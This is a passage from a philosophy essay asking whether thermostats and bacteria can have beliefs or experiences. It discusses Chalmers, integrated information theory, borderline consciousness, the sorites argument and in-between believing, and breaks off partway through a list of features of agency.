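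The strangest of these differences is that nothing in the bacterium sets how much food is enough, whereas a thermostat has a setting for the room. The cell's feedback keeps its receptors' activity constant, and the cell finds food through brief departures from that level. It therefore has no equivalent of McCarthy's three beliefs about the room, and the best candidate for a belief is something like "Things are getting better."

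Whether that belief could be false depends on how we word it. In Brown and Berg's well-mixed solution, "Things are getting better" was true because conditions were improving, but "It is better in this direction" was false. The second wording is arguably the one that matters, since longer runs evolved because they usually took cells to food. The same choice arises with a thermostat, whose belief could be about the room or about the air at its sensor.

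The cell lacks most of what philosophers have required of a believer. It has no record of where food is, so it cannot return to a place it has left. It does not learn which chemicals are worth following, and it draws no conclusions. Because its receptors detect chemicals directly, it would fail Fodor's test, as his paramecia do. Its adaptation slightly resembles the constancy that Burge required but works in the opposite way, cancelling the background concentration instead of keeping track of it.

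The variety of its inputs is a better argument that the bacterium has beliefs, because Jonathan Bennett's condition for belief was that no single mechanism should explain everything a goal explains. Sugars, amino acids and oxygen act through different receptor systems, but they all change the chance of a tumble. The rule "tumble less when the combined signal improves" explains the responses about as well as "it is looking for food", so the bacterium is only slightly closer to meeting Bennett's condition than a thermostat is.

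### Needs of its own

An engineer could give all these abilities to a small swimming robot, so none of them depends on being alive. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that what mattered was life itself. In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, he objected to a wartime essay in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had called a target-seeking torpedo's behaviour purposeful, saying that they had confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the purposes of the people who fire it, but it makes no difference to the torpedo whether it hits anything.

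An animal is different, on Jonas's view, because it has needs. A living thing must continually replace the material it is made of or it dies, so it has something to gain or lose by what it does. A thermostat doesn't have to keep working to remain a thermostat, and connecting a sensor to a motor doesn't give a machine anything to gain or lose, however good the feedback.

Later writers in the tradition now called enactive developed this idea. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined a living system as one that produces the components that produce it. Evan Thompson used the example of bacteria swimming towards sugar. The sugar would be there without them, but it is food only for something that lives on it. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that staying alive is all or nothing, and added that an organism must also register whether it is nearing the limits of what it can survive, and act on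 this.

This answers one objection to the claim that a thermostat can have beliefs. If a candle makes a thermostat's state false, that is apparently because people want the device to track the room's temperature, whereas a bacterium that swims away from food makes a mistake by a standard that nobody set. But having needs is not the same as having beliefs. An oak needs water, but it does not follow that any state of the oak represents the soil as dry. Jonas's argument supports ascribing something like a goal to the bacterium, but leaves open whether any of its states has content.

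It is also unclear how much the cell's needs control its swimming from moment to moment. *E. coli* responds to α-methylaspartate, a relative of aspartate that it cannot use as food. Its receptors detect the chemical, not whether the cell is being nourished. An organism whose swimming depended on how well it was feeding would better meet Di Paolo's requirement.

Functionalists, who hold that what a state does matters more than what it is made of, reply that a machine could have needs too. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby described a machine that has to keep certain "essential variables" within limits. As Asaro explains in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, when an essential variable goes outside its limits, the machine varies other quantities at random until that variable is back in range. *E. coli* does much the same when it tumbles and tries a new direction.

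If a thermostat's own battery failed below 10°C, the thermostat would have to keep the room warm to keep working, which would give it something like a stake in the temperature. Yet its switch would respond to cold air exactly as before, and it would seem no more of a believer. Jonas could say that this is not a real need, because the thermostat does not build or repair itself. A functionalist would then ask why building one's own parts should affect what one believes about a room. The enactive writers are better at explaining why it matters for goals than why it matters for beliefs.

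### Agents with agendas

In *Cognition all the way down* (2020), the biologist Michael Levin and Daniel Dennett also took the functionalist side. They complained that biologists treat talk of what cells seek or figure out as mere metaphor, and that this caution "has gone too far". They also rejected the view that people have real goals while everything else has only "as if" goals. Levin and Dennett wrote that the scale of an agent's goals matters, not the "irrelevant details of the materials or backstory". A single cell's goals are about the size of the cell, with little memory or anticipation, while tissues, brains and swarms can pursue larger ones. Mind Matters' *Are Our Minds Just an Extension of the Minds of Our Cells?* (2020) quotes the passage about irrelevant details in order to criticise it.

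A thermostat is hard to place on this scale because the room it regulates is much larger than a bacterium, but its memory is much poorer than the bacterium's. The blog post *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), on SelfAwarePatterns, raises a similar problem about AI systems, which can easily take in information from distant sources but may struggle with their immediate surroundings. Spatial size and length of memory need not increase together, so there may be no single ranking that places the cell above the thermostat.

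Levin and Dennett's claim is also more modest than it sounds. They called cells agents with agendas, "even if unthinking ones", but did not say that cells are conscious. Having an agenda without thinking falls short of believing something.

Pamela Lyon, who studies cognition in organisms with simple nervous systems or none, goes further and endorses Maturana's view that cognition arose with single-celled life and that nervous systems only made it more complex, in an essay quoted in Mind Matters' *Would Cognition in Bacteria “Dethrone” Humans?* (2021). Lyon calls the study of these early forms basal cognition. Its researchers treat cognition as a set of abilities, including memory, learning, decision-making and anticipation, and look for each of them across the living world.

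In her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor argued that when biologists write that a fruit fly decides, they mean it literally, and often with good reason. Part of her case was that the same mathematical models fit very different creatures. For example, a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold describes how long people take to make a choice and how long fruit flies take to choose between similar smells.

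But the same mathematics also applies to systems beyond Figdor's examples, since integral feedback describes many ordinary heating controllers as well as a bacterium. If sharing a model were enough to share a mental ability, those controllers would have any ability we ascribed to the bacterium on that basis. Figdor herself later joined the critics. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, 2025) reports her objection that models of feedback leave out how the behaviour they describe is related, by descent and in concept, to the behaviour of animals we already count as cognitive.

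They also report two other criticisms. Loy and colleagues see no irrefutable evidence that "learning" in organisms without neurons is remotely like what cognitive scientists call learning. Fred Adams holds that cognition requires states with the kind of content that lets a person believe the air is cold without believing anything about molecules, and he thinks bacteria have no such states.

*Mind Everywhere* (2026) answers the complaint that it is odd to expect cognition without a brain by pointing out that ion channels and other mechanisms that brains use are ancient, and that bacterial colonies already use some of them for signalling. This is good evidence about where brains came from, but old parts can acquire new uses. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims give the example of the genes that lay out the body from head to tail, which a coconut crab and a star-nosed mole share despite looking nothing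 alike. Two species may also have evolved similar abilities separately, so a resemblance between a bacterium and an animal does not show that their common ancestor had the ability.

### Discoveries and decisions about words

Some of these disputes are about what organisms can do. Experiments on the single-celled *Stentor coeruleus* and on a slime mould provide evidence of habituation, a simple form of learning in which a response fades as a harmless stimulus is repeated. The experiments could have turned out differently, and their results change what we should expect these organisms to do next. The same is true of the discovery of mutants that could not compare the present with the past.

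Other disagreements are about what to call abilities that nobody disputes. Nesin and Chandrankunnel (2025), in *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria*, report that critics deny that an individual bacterium makes choices. Those critics may agree with everyone else about how long the runs last, and tracking more cells would not change their minds. *Returning to Life Itself* (2026) argues that this whole debate is conceptually flawed because people insist on ruling whether something counts as cognition before they try to understand it.

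Some definitions of cognition can still be better than others. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) define it as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, so that they can compare cells, brains and machines. A thermostat has that capacity to a slight degree. The definition is useful for such comparisons, but it gives us no new reason to think that a thermostat believes anything. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims point out a problem with extending the term to all life. If every organism is cognitive by definition, the question of when cognition evolved becomes the question of when life began, and later changes are only elaborations.

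Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, suggest measuring how efficiently a system searches for solutions instead of looking for a dividing line. Berg's figures allow a rough estimate of this for *E. coli*. A cell that drifts up a gradient at 1.7 micrometres per second travels one millimetre in about ten minutes. A cell with the same swimming speed that tumbled without regard to food would typically take about an hour to get that far, and would be as likely to go the wrong way. To travel one centimetre, the first cell would take about an hour and a half, and the second would typically take about four days.

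The advantage is therefore about sixfold over a millimetre and sixtyfold over a centimetre, so the score depends on the task we set. It measures a real ability, and a thermostat would also score well compared with a switch flipped at random. But a high score would show only that a system is good at a task, and Searle could accept this about both the bacterium and the thermostat without ascribing a belief to either.

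## Whether a thermostat could have experience

Even if a thermostat believes that the room is too cold, it may feel nothing. Anyone who follows McCarthy in ascribing mental qualities one at a time can say that it has this belief but no feelings. By contrast, the philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that there might be something it is like to be a thermostat, although he "would not claim that a thermostat can think".

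Chalmers thought that thinking largely consists of states that play complicated causal roles, so it almost certainly requires a complex system. He could find no such requirement for experience, so a thermostat might have experience without thinking. In a later reply to Searle, he added that many mental words have a strong sense, which requires consciousness, and a weak sense, which does not. Subliminal perception, for example, is perception only in the weak sense. A thermostat could likewise have beliefs in the weak sense, whether or not it feels anything.

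### From people down to thermostats

Chalmers held that no description of what a system does can explain why it has experiences, so he looked for basic laws connecting physical processes to experience. One candidate was that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential. He defined information broadly, as present wherever differences in one thing make a difference to another, which includes car engines and compact-disc players. One could restrict the law to certain kinds of information, or accept that all information comes with experience. He used the thermostat to explore the second option.

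Chalmers's thermostat has three information states, which lead to heating, cooling and no action. On the unrestricted law, it has a different, correspondingly simple experience in each state. Chalmers compared these experiences to seeing all black, all white or all grey, then withdrew the comparison because even a plain grey field has too much structure. A thermostat that only runs a furnace would presumably have two experiences, one for each switch position. At 20°C, between its thresholds, its experience would depend on whether the room had last been cold or hot.

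To make the idea that a thermostat could have experience seem less crazy, Chalmers started with humans and considered progressively simpler animals. Few people doubt that dogs, or even mice, have experiences. A mouse can tell many things apart by sight, and its experience plausibly contains about as many differences. Similar reasoning applies to lizards, fish and slugs. If experience ended somewhere among these animals, it would either go from fairly rich to nothing in one step or decline faster than perception, leaving some animals that perceived a great deal but experienced very little. Chalmers found both unlikely. He expected experience to reach its simplest possible form before it vanished, and thought that form would most naturally be found in a system that makes only one or two distinctions and acts on them.

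The weak point is the assumption that experience corresponds to the distinctions a system makes, because in people it often doesn't. The pupil of the eye narrows in bright light through a simple feedback loop, and nobody feels it happen. Chalmers recognised that most of the information our brains process seems to be unconscious. He replied that, under the unrestricted law, this information also comes with experience, but the experience is not *ours*. A single neuron might have its own experience, as a thermostat might. This reply is consistent, but it means that each of us contains many other subjects of experience, which Chalmers himself found harder to accept than a conscious thermostat.

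He had tried out the idea in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, a response to a proposal that small artificial neural networks could serve as models of consciousness. If a network with five units will do, he asked, why not a thermostat? He imagined a traumatised creature left able to sense only the difference between hot and cold, and argued that it would still have experiences. That seems right, and it shows that an experience can be very simple. But the creature presumably still has most of a brain, so the example doesn't show that a very simple machine can have experiences.

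### Objections and hedges

Chalmers considered several reasons for thinking a conscious thermostat absurd:

- A thermostat seems too simple to have any room for consciousness. But we wouldn't find consciousness by looking inside a brain either.
- We understand completely how a thermostat works without mentioning experience. Chalmers thought the same would be true of the brain once we understood it.
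- Someone could build a thermostat without putting any consciousness in. Parents also produce a brain without adding consciousness as an extra part.
- There is nobody inside to have the experiences. There is nobody inside a brain either, and the subject, if there is one, goes with the whole system.

These replies show that the objections prove too much. However, the evidence for experience is still stronger for brains than for thermostats, because each of us knows from our own case that at least one brain comes with experience. The replies also assume that no account of how the brain works could explain experience, and many philosophers reject that assumption.

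Another objection is that thermostats are not alive. Chalmers answered that a silicon copy of a brain might be conscious without being alive. *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* disagrees with him, arguing that consciousness is an adaptation for dealing with the problems of living, so we have no reason to attribute it to most non-living things. This is close to Hans Jonas's view that only living things have needs, and it would give a reason other than complexity for thinking that experience disappears somewhere between slugs and thermostats.

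Chalmers was more tentative than his critics sometimes suggested. He wrote that his descent from complex systems to simple ones proved nothing, and that he was much less confident of panpsychism, the view that mind or experience is everywhere, than of his claim that experience is something over and above the physical. He allowed that thermostats might have only "protophenomenal" properties, unfamiliar ingredients of experience. He also considered restricting the law to information that a system amplifies, meaning information that has a large effect on what happens next. A thermostat might well qualify, since a slight bend in a metal strip controls a furnace. Searle, in a 1997 review of the book, took him to be committed to panpsychism. Chalmers replied that he was agnostic about it, and that he had called even the two-aspect view of information more likely wrong than right.

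### One bit of consciousness

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, offers a mathematical rule for which systems have experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from features that they think every experience must have, such as being a unified whole, and infer what a physical system needs to have experiences. Two of these requirements matter most for simple devices. The system's parts must affect one another, so that the system affects itself as well as its surroundings. The system as a whole must also constrain its own past and future states in a way that its parts, taken separately, do not. Integrated information measures how much is lost by dividing the system, and the theory takes the total, written Φ, to be the quantity of consciousness.

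Suppose two photodiodes, which respond to light, are not connected to each other. Each is either on or off, so the pair has four possible states, and being in one of them amounts to two bits of information. But dividing the pair loses no information, so its integrated information is zero.

In 2008, Tononi wrote that a single photodiode with two states "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness". The figure comes from counting equally likely states, as with Dretske's speedometer, and two such states give one bit.

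The 2014 version of integrated information theory, in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, distinguishes two photodiodes by their wiring. In the first, a detector passes its state to an output. Nothing in the device affects the detector, and the output affects nothing in the device, so the theory counts it as unconscious. In the second, the detector has two light inputs and a third input from a "predictor", which copies the detector's previous state. The detector turns on if at least two of its three inputs are on. The detector and predictor affect each other, the device's integrated information (Φ) is 1, and the theory counts it as minimally conscious.

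This second photodiode works much like a thermostat with a temperature band. The detector turns on when both lights are on and turns off when both are off. When only one is on, the detector stays as it was, if the predictor has had time to catch up. According to the paper, a temperature detector with the same mechanism would have the same experience. That experience would be roughly "it is like this rather than not like this", and would not be about light or heat. It would also be the same whichever of the two parts was on, whereas Chalmers's thermostat has a different experience in each state.

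The predictor affects the detector only when exactly one light is on, and the theory treats outside inputs as fixed background. A thermostat built this way would therefore presumably have its tiny experience only while the room was between 19°C and 21°C. In a colder or hotter room, the temperature alone would determine the thermostat's state, so there would be no feedback inside the device and it would feel nothing.

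A thermostat with one threshold, whose sensor just moves a switch, resembles the unconscious photodiode. Its feedback runs through the furnace and the air. If we count those as parts of the system, every part affects the others and is affected by them. The theory assigns experience to whichever set of parts has more integrated information than any overlapping set, so the candidate might be the heating system together with the air in the room, rather than the thermostat alone.

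In integrated information theory, experience depends on how a device is wired, so two devices that behave alike can differ in experience. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* compares a network full of feedback with a larger one that has none but gives the same outputs over at least four steps. The first has a Φ of 0.76, and the second is a "zombie", which behaves the same way without experience. Dennett's account of belief allows no such difference. The possibility of zombies makes the theory hard to test because, as Hanson and Walker (2019) point out in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, we do not know whether any outside observation can confirm what a system feels.

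All these figures come from small imaginary networks. In *Integrated information theory* (2026), Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, point out that nobody has calculated Φ for a real physical system and argue that it is not well defined for such systems. The calculation must consider every way of dividing a system into parts and states, and for each one it needs the probabilities of the next state given only the present one. Some descriptions don't supply these probabilities, such as one that gives a heated room's temperature but not the position of the switch.

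Barrett and colleagues also accept that the theory implies a kind of panpsychism. In this theory, every piece of matter belongs to exactly one system with experience at any moment. Most of these systems are minute, and Tononi and others call them "ontological dust". A thermostat without internal feedback would then have no experience of its own, but it would be made of things with tiny experiences or belong to something larger that had experience. Barrett and colleagues suggest calling the minute cases "proto-consciousness" and keeping "consciousness" for systems complex enough to be compared with a waking person.

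### Searle against Koch and Tononi

Searle criticized integrated information theory in 2013, in a review of a book by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. He mainly objected that information exists only relative to an observer, whereas a pain exists whatever anyone else thinks. Koch and Tononi replied in The New York Review of Books that their theory also starts from the fact that consciousness doesn't depend on an observer. They said the information it measures is the difference a system makes to itself, not a message that an observer reads. Searle answered that a photodiode's information still depends on someone who knows what the device does, since "the photodiode by itself knows nothing."

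Koch and Tononi have the stronger argument here. Whether a predictor's state affects a detector does not depend on who is watching, even if the word "information" suggests a reader. The neuroscientist Romain Brette gives a sharper version of the worry in *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*. He argues that a state is informative because it rules out alternatives, but the observer lists those alternatives, and a photodiode does not know that it could have been in another state. Defenders of the theory can answer that the alternatives are the states the device could be in, whether or not it knows of them. It is harder to settle how many states there are, because a real photodiode's current varies continuously. Under the theory, the correct division into states is the one that gives the highest value, but according to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has investigated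 how to find it.

Searle also disagreed with Koch and Tononi about panpsychism. He had written that consciousness cannot spread over the universe "like a thin veneer of jam", because there must be a point where one person's ends and another's begins. Koch and Tononi agreed, and said that their theory provides such boundaries. Under the theory, each American is conscious but the United States as a whole is not. Koch also quoted the remark approvingly in the Santa Barbara Independent (2013). But in The New York Review of Books, Searle quoted Koch's own book, which describes the theory as "an elaborate version of panpsychism". Boundaries between subjects resolve Searle's objection about spreading, but they do not reduce the number of subjects the theory counts as conscious.

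Searle's "deepest objection" was that even if we could read a system's integrated information straight from its physics, we would have no reason to think the system felt anything. Defenders of the theory regard the link between integrated information and feeling as an inference to a good explanation, supported by evidence from human brains. For example, a magnetic pulse produces more varied and widespread brain activity in conscious people than in people who are deeply asleep or under anaesthetic. Barrett and colleagues consider these results encouraging but equally compatible with weaker versions of the theory that make no claims about photodiodes.

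### Can experience have borderline cases?

Dennett imagined turning a simple thermostat into a person in small steps and found no single point at which belief begins. One possible explanation is that some systems in the middle are borderline cases, which neither clearly have beliefs nor clearly lack them. Many philosophers think that experience cannot have borderline cases, and if they are right, this explanation would not work for experience.

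Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, lists Michael Antony, Jonathan Simon and Chalmers among those who reject borderline cases of consciousness, and says that people often reject them because they seem inconceivable. When we try to imagine being in one, we imagine some faint or confused experience, which is still an experience. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* compares consciousness to a lamp and points out that "a dim light is still a definite light". An experience with vague content is not necessarily a borderline case either. Someone who pictures a speckled hen without picturing a definite number of speckles is still definitely picturing a hen.

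Chalmers used this view to support the claim that a thermostat could have experience. He thought it would be odd if a system with *n* elements had no experience and one with *n* + 1 did. We can decline to say which hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald, because being bald is nothing more than having few enough hairs. On his view, experience is not made up of simpler facts in this way, so every system must either have it or lack it. Any particular cut-off seems arbitrary, and the simplest theory has no cut-off.

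Schwitzgebel argues that there are borderline cases of experience. Most scientific theories, he argues, base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares a piece of information, and none gives a reason to draw an exact line. In the blog post *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), he replies that the demand to imagine a borderline case is paradoxical, because it requires imagining what the state is definitely like when there may be no definite answer. This reply removes an objection but doesn't make borderline experience any easier to understand. It will also persuade only those who think that experience depends on the physical facts in roughly the way baldness depends on hair.

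Schwitzgebel sets out four possible views, which have different consequences for the descent:

| View | Going down from people | The thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| There is a sharp line | experience stops at one exact step | has experience only if the line is below it |
| There are borderline cases | experience gives way to cases with no definite answer, then to none | may be well below them |
| Everything is conscious | experience never stops | has experience |
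| Nothing is conscious | there was none to begin with | has none |

If borderline cases are possible, Chalmers's question of where experience should "wink out" no longer gives us a reason to attribute experience to the thermostat. Experience might fade out somewhere among jellyfish or snails without any single step at which it ended. Chalmers himself noted that his alternative of protophenomenal properties would also permit a gradual start. If borderline cases are impossible, we have to accept either a sharp line or experience in even the simplest systems. But a sharp line need not be arbitrary. According to integrated information theory, adding a single connection from the predictor back to the detector gives a photodiode a little experience where it had none, and the theory gives a reason for drawing the line there.

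Even panpsychists may face this choice. Schwitzgebel points out that if every electron is conscious, we can still ask which combinations of particles are conscious. Unless all of them are, including a thermostat together with half a sofa, the line between those that are and those that aren't must be either sharp or vague.

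## Whether a graded quality has a lower limit

Borderline cases of belief are easier to accept than borderline cases of experience, because we don't have to imagine what being in such a state would be like. Perhaps the thermostat is a borderline believer. Dennett's view that it differs from us only in degree suggests something like this, but we cannot assess that view until we know which quality varies in degree.

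### Four things that could vary

The simplest candidate for the graded quality is the number of beliefs a system has. On McCarthy's account, a thermostat has two or three possible beliefs and holds one at a time, while a person has more beliefs than anyone could list.

Beliefs can also differ in how much information they contain. Suppose a thermostat's sensor has 32 equally likely states, half of which count as too cold. "The room is too cold" rules out 16 states and so carries one bit of information. If "The room is at 17 degrees" fits only one state, it rules out 31 and carries five bits.

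Systems also differ in how many separate abilities they have, such as learning, drawing conclusions and recombining the parts of a thought. Finally, ascribing beliefs to a system can improve our predictions of it a great deal, a little or not at all.

The degree to which a system qualifies as a believer is different from its degree of confidence. A thermostat might barely qualify as a believer and still be fully confident, since we can consistently interpret its closed switch as complete certainty that the room is cold.

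The four quantities need not rise together. A more finely graded sensor gives a thermostat richer content but no new ability. Ten thermostats in one box have ten times as many beliefs as one, if they have any, but we can still predict them perfectly well from their switching rules. Each quantity also has its own zero:

| What varies | What zero would be | The simple thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| number of beliefs | having none | McCarthy says one at a time, Searle says none |
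| richness of content | a state that rules nothing out | above zero, if its states have content |
| separate abilities | having none of those on the list | close to zero |
| gain from the ascription | predicting no better with beliefs than without | about zero for an engineer |

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) recommends treating belief as continuous and multidimensional, so that we can credit language models with something like beliefs and still distinguish them from people and from simpler systems. This lets us describe how a thermostat differs from a dog without first deciding whether either is a believer. But a scale with several dimensions has no single lower limit. We still have to decide whether scoring zero on one dimension, for example by drawing no conclusions at all, is enough to exclude a system, or whether it must score zero on all of them.

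### The continuity argument

Dennett's series of thermostats started with the simplest and ended with us, and he found no magic moment at which representation began. If we go down the series instead, we get an argument that the thermostat has beliefs:

1. A person has beliefs.
2. We can get from a person to a simple thermostat by a long series of small changes, each of which removes or replaces one memory, one connection or one part.
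3. If a system in the series has beliefs, so does the next one down.
4. Therefore, the thermostat has beliefs.

The second premise describes a thought experiment, and most people will grant it. The third is much more doubtful, because a premise just like it leads to the opposite conclusion. If a thermostat has no beliefs, and adding one connection cannot turn a non-believer into a believer, then going up the series, people have no beliefs either. The downward argument also applies to things simpler than a thermostat. If we remove the furnace and the switch, then file the metal strip down to a speck, the same reasoning implies that the speck has beliefs. McCarthy could not accept that, because he wanted to ascribe beliefs to thermostats but not to stones.

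Ancient Greek philosophers called this pattern the sorites, from their word for a heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap seems to leave a heap. Repeating this step seems to show that a single grain is a heap. But the lack of an obvious boundary does not prove that a single grain is a heap, or that everything in Dennett's series believes something.

The third premise seems plausible because almost every instance of it may be true. Suppose the series has 10,000 steps, and exactly one of them, we don't know which, leads from the last believer to the first non-believer. Any step we examine has a 99.99 per cent chance of not being that one. We would be right to trust any single step, even though the premise is false when applied to all of them.

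A small physical change can also have a large effect. Removing one stone can bring down an arch, and cutting one wire between a thermostat and its furnace stops the thermostat from regulating the room. To show that belief never disappears in one step, we would therefore have to show both that the steps are small and that the property belief depends on changes gradually. Dennett has a reason to think it does, because he bases belief on predictive success, which probably declines gradually.

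The opposite mistake is to infer a boundary from clear cases at both ends. Someone with 100,000 hairs is not bald and someone with none is, but it does not follow that some exact number of hairs separates the two. Searle's clear cases, such as his understanding of English and his adding machine's "zero" understanding, show that some things lack understanding, but not that there is a sharp line between having it and lacking it, or where such a line would fall. The speck of metal would be a safer example of something without beliefs than the thermostat, which is disputed.

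### Sharp lines, gaps and degrees of truth

Philosophers have proposed several theories of what goes wrong in arguments like this one, and these theories have different consequences for the sentence "The thermostat has a belief."

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover. On this view, there is a precise number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap. Likewise, some system in our series is the last one that believes anything, and the third premise is false at that one step. The sentence about the thermostat is either true or false, so either McCarthy or Searle is right, although we may never find out which. Anyone who accepts this view must also accept that the way people use the word "believes" somehow sets the boundary at one exact connection in a machine that nobody has ever built.

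On another theory, borderline statements are neither true nor false. Suppose we list every acceptable way of giving "believes" a sharp meaning. A statement is true if it comes out true on all of them, false if it comes out false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Some possible sharp meanings, each stricter than the one before, are as follows:

| To believe something is to have a state that ... | Thermostat | Thermostat that learned when to heat | Dog | Adult human |
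|---|---|---|---|---|
| tracks the world and guides action toward a goal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| also came to guide action through learning | no | yes | yes | yes |
| also leads to further conclusions | no | no | probably | yes |
| its owner can also defend in words | no | no | no | yes |

It is true that adults have beliefs, because they have them on every row. If all four meanings are acceptable, it is neither true nor false that the thermostat has beliefs, and the same goes for the dog. If the meaning in the top row is too generous to be acceptable, it is false that the thermostat has beliefs. The dispute is therefore about which meanings are acceptable. The third premise of the continuity argument is false on this theory, because every sharp meaning puts a last believer somewhere in the series, though not always in the same place.

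We could instead let truth come in degrees, from 0 for wholly false to 1 for wholly true. Suppose the series has 1,000 steps, and the statement that a system has beliefs becomes less true by 0.001 at each step. On a common rule for "if ... then" statements, each instance of the third premise is then true to degree 0.999. The small losses add up over the series, from a wholly true statement about a person to a wholly false one about the last system. On this theory, the statement that the thermostat has a belief might be true to degree 0.05, which would make Searle nearly right and McCarthy very slightly right. This differs from a 5 per cent chance that the thermostat has a belief, since we might know everything about the device and still give the same figure. But nobody can show that the figure is 0.05 and not 0.1 or 0, and there is still a sharp line where the degree first reaches 0.

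The continuity argument does not prove its conclusion under any of the theories of vagueness. Nor do these theories determine how to classify the thermostat, because that depends on what belief is as well as on how vague words work.

### In-between believing

Some borderline cases of belief are much more familiar than the thermostat. Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) argues that people are often in states that we cannot accurately describe either as believing something or as failing to believe it. One of his examples is his belief about the surname of Konstantin, a student who lived across the hall from him in his first year at university. Schwitzgebel fully held this belief at the time, and by eighty he will have forgotten Konstantin entirely. In between, he will remember the name in some situations and not in others. He found it odd to suppose that the belief vanishes at a particular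 moment.

Schwitzgebel explained such cases using Gilbert Ryle's account of belief as a set of dispositions, or tendencies. Someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin tends to skate warily, warn other skaters, object when people say it is safe, and imagine what might happen. On Schwitzgebel's account, the more of these tendencies someone has, and the more central they are to our picture of such a believer, the more appropriate it is to say the person has the belief.

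The same test applies to the belief that a room is too cold. A person with this belief may turn up the heating, put on a jumper, shut the window, complain, disagree with anyone who finds the room warm and worry about the pipes. A thermostat only turns on the heating. The account implies that "believes" describes the thermostat badly, but it doesn't determine whether one tendency out of six is enough for an in-between case or too few to count at all.

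In *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, Rowbottom (2007) doubted that anyone could say what proportion of the relevant tendencies a person has, because it is unclear how many there are. The same problem arises for the thermostat, whose tendencies to heat at 18, 17 and 16 degrees could count as one or as many.

He also imagined a prankster who is sure the ice is thin but warns nobody, because he would enjoy seeing someone fall through. The prankster lacks several of the usual tendencies and still fully believes that the ice is thin. This is a good objection to measuring belief by counting tendencies, but it does not strengthen the case that a thermostat has beliefs. The prankster keeps quiet because of something else he wants, and the thermostat has no such motive for leaving the window open.

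Rowbottom thought that ordinary degrees of confidence could explain most of Schwitzgebel's cases, if a person's confidence varies with the situation. That might work for a half-forgotten surname but not for the thermostat, since we can ask how confident a system is only if we already grant that it has beliefs.

Another, more basic difference between the half-forgotten surname and the thermostat is that the man trying to remember the name has many other beliefs, so he is clearly a believer and only this one belief is in doubt. Such examples make it plausible that a particular belief can fade gradually, but it is a further claim that something with no clear beliefs can be partly a believer.

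### "Sort of"

In his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, Dennett recommended the phrase "sort of" (he wrote "sorta") for cases like this. He argued that we can explain a mind as made of parts that only sort of understand their jobs, and those parts as made of simpler parts that understand even less. He compared this with evolution, in which animals that were sort of mammals came before the first clear mammals. Anyone who insists that every mammal must have had a mammal for a mother must conclude, absurdly, that there have never been any mammals.

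The phrase is useful for explaining how a mind could arise from mindless parts. It is much less useful for deciding whether a thermostat has beliefs, because it has at least three meanings:

- A turquoise tile is sort of blue because it is a borderline case.
- A penguin is sort of an odd bird, but it is definitely a bird.
- A wooden decoy is sort of a duck, although it is not a duck at all.

McCarthy could say that the thermostat "sort of believes" the room is too cold, meaning that it has an atypical belief, as a penguin is an atypical bird. Searle could accept the same sentence, meaning that the thermostat only resembles a believer, as a decoy resembles a duck. Someone who thought it a borderline case could accept it too. Because all three can accept the sentence without changing their minds, it obscures their disagreement over whether the thermostat believes anything.

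Dennett could reply that there is no further fact to hide, and that asking us to choose between the three meanings is like asking which animal was the first mammal. But this reply assumes that the thermostat is like the turquoise tile, and it gives someone who compares the thermostat with the decoy no reason to agree.

Schwitzgebel accepted that there are in-between cases of believing, but thought it unnatural to say that someone "sort of" represents something. Rowbottom answered that one representation can be better than another, as a wooden scale model of the Houses of Parliament is more accurate than an impressionist painting. He is right, but the painting is still definitely a picture of Parliament, and a state can likewise represent something badly without being a borderline case of a representation.

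### Setting a floor

We might still want a level below which nothing counts as a believer. One way to set it is to require that ascribing beliefs be useful. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, apply this test to "rational agents", their term for systems that engineers describe in terms of goals, beliefs and intentions. They grant that a thermostat makes decisions and that we could ascribe a goal to it, but they think its behaviour is too simple for this to be useful. Ascribing beliefs to a self-driving car is clearly useful, because an inspector who finds that the car broke the speed limit needs to know whether it had a false belief about the limit or believed that speeding was the only way to avoid a crash.

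This lower limit suits Fisher and colleagues, who want to know when a description is worth using. If it is treated as a lower limit for belief itself, one could object, as McCarthy does, that an ascription can be legitimate without being useful. It also leaves the thermostat very close to the limit, as the calculations comparing goals with rules showed.

Another approach is to name an ability that every believer must have. An engineer can often check whether a system has that ability, regardless of how anyone uses the description. But it is hard to decide which ability to require. Levine compares a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, with a chess engine, which plans many moves ahead towards checkmate, and a human being, who chooses goals and revises them. The chess engine meets the requirement if the ability is planning, but neither it nor the thermostat does if the ability is revising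 one's own goals. Abilities also come in degrees, so the sorites problem can arise again for whichever one we choose. A thermostat that looks one minute ahead plans a little, and we would have to decide whether that is enough.

We can also stipulate a floor for some purpose, as a law does when it sets the voting age at 18. Nobody thinks that people change suddenly on their eighteenth birthday, but elections need a rule. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a floor of this kind for AI agents, in a paper about assistants that decide for themselves when to act. To count as an agent, a system must have five features, at least in part:

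- lasting commitments, which the paper calls standing intent
- perception of its situation
- appraisal of how much the situation matters
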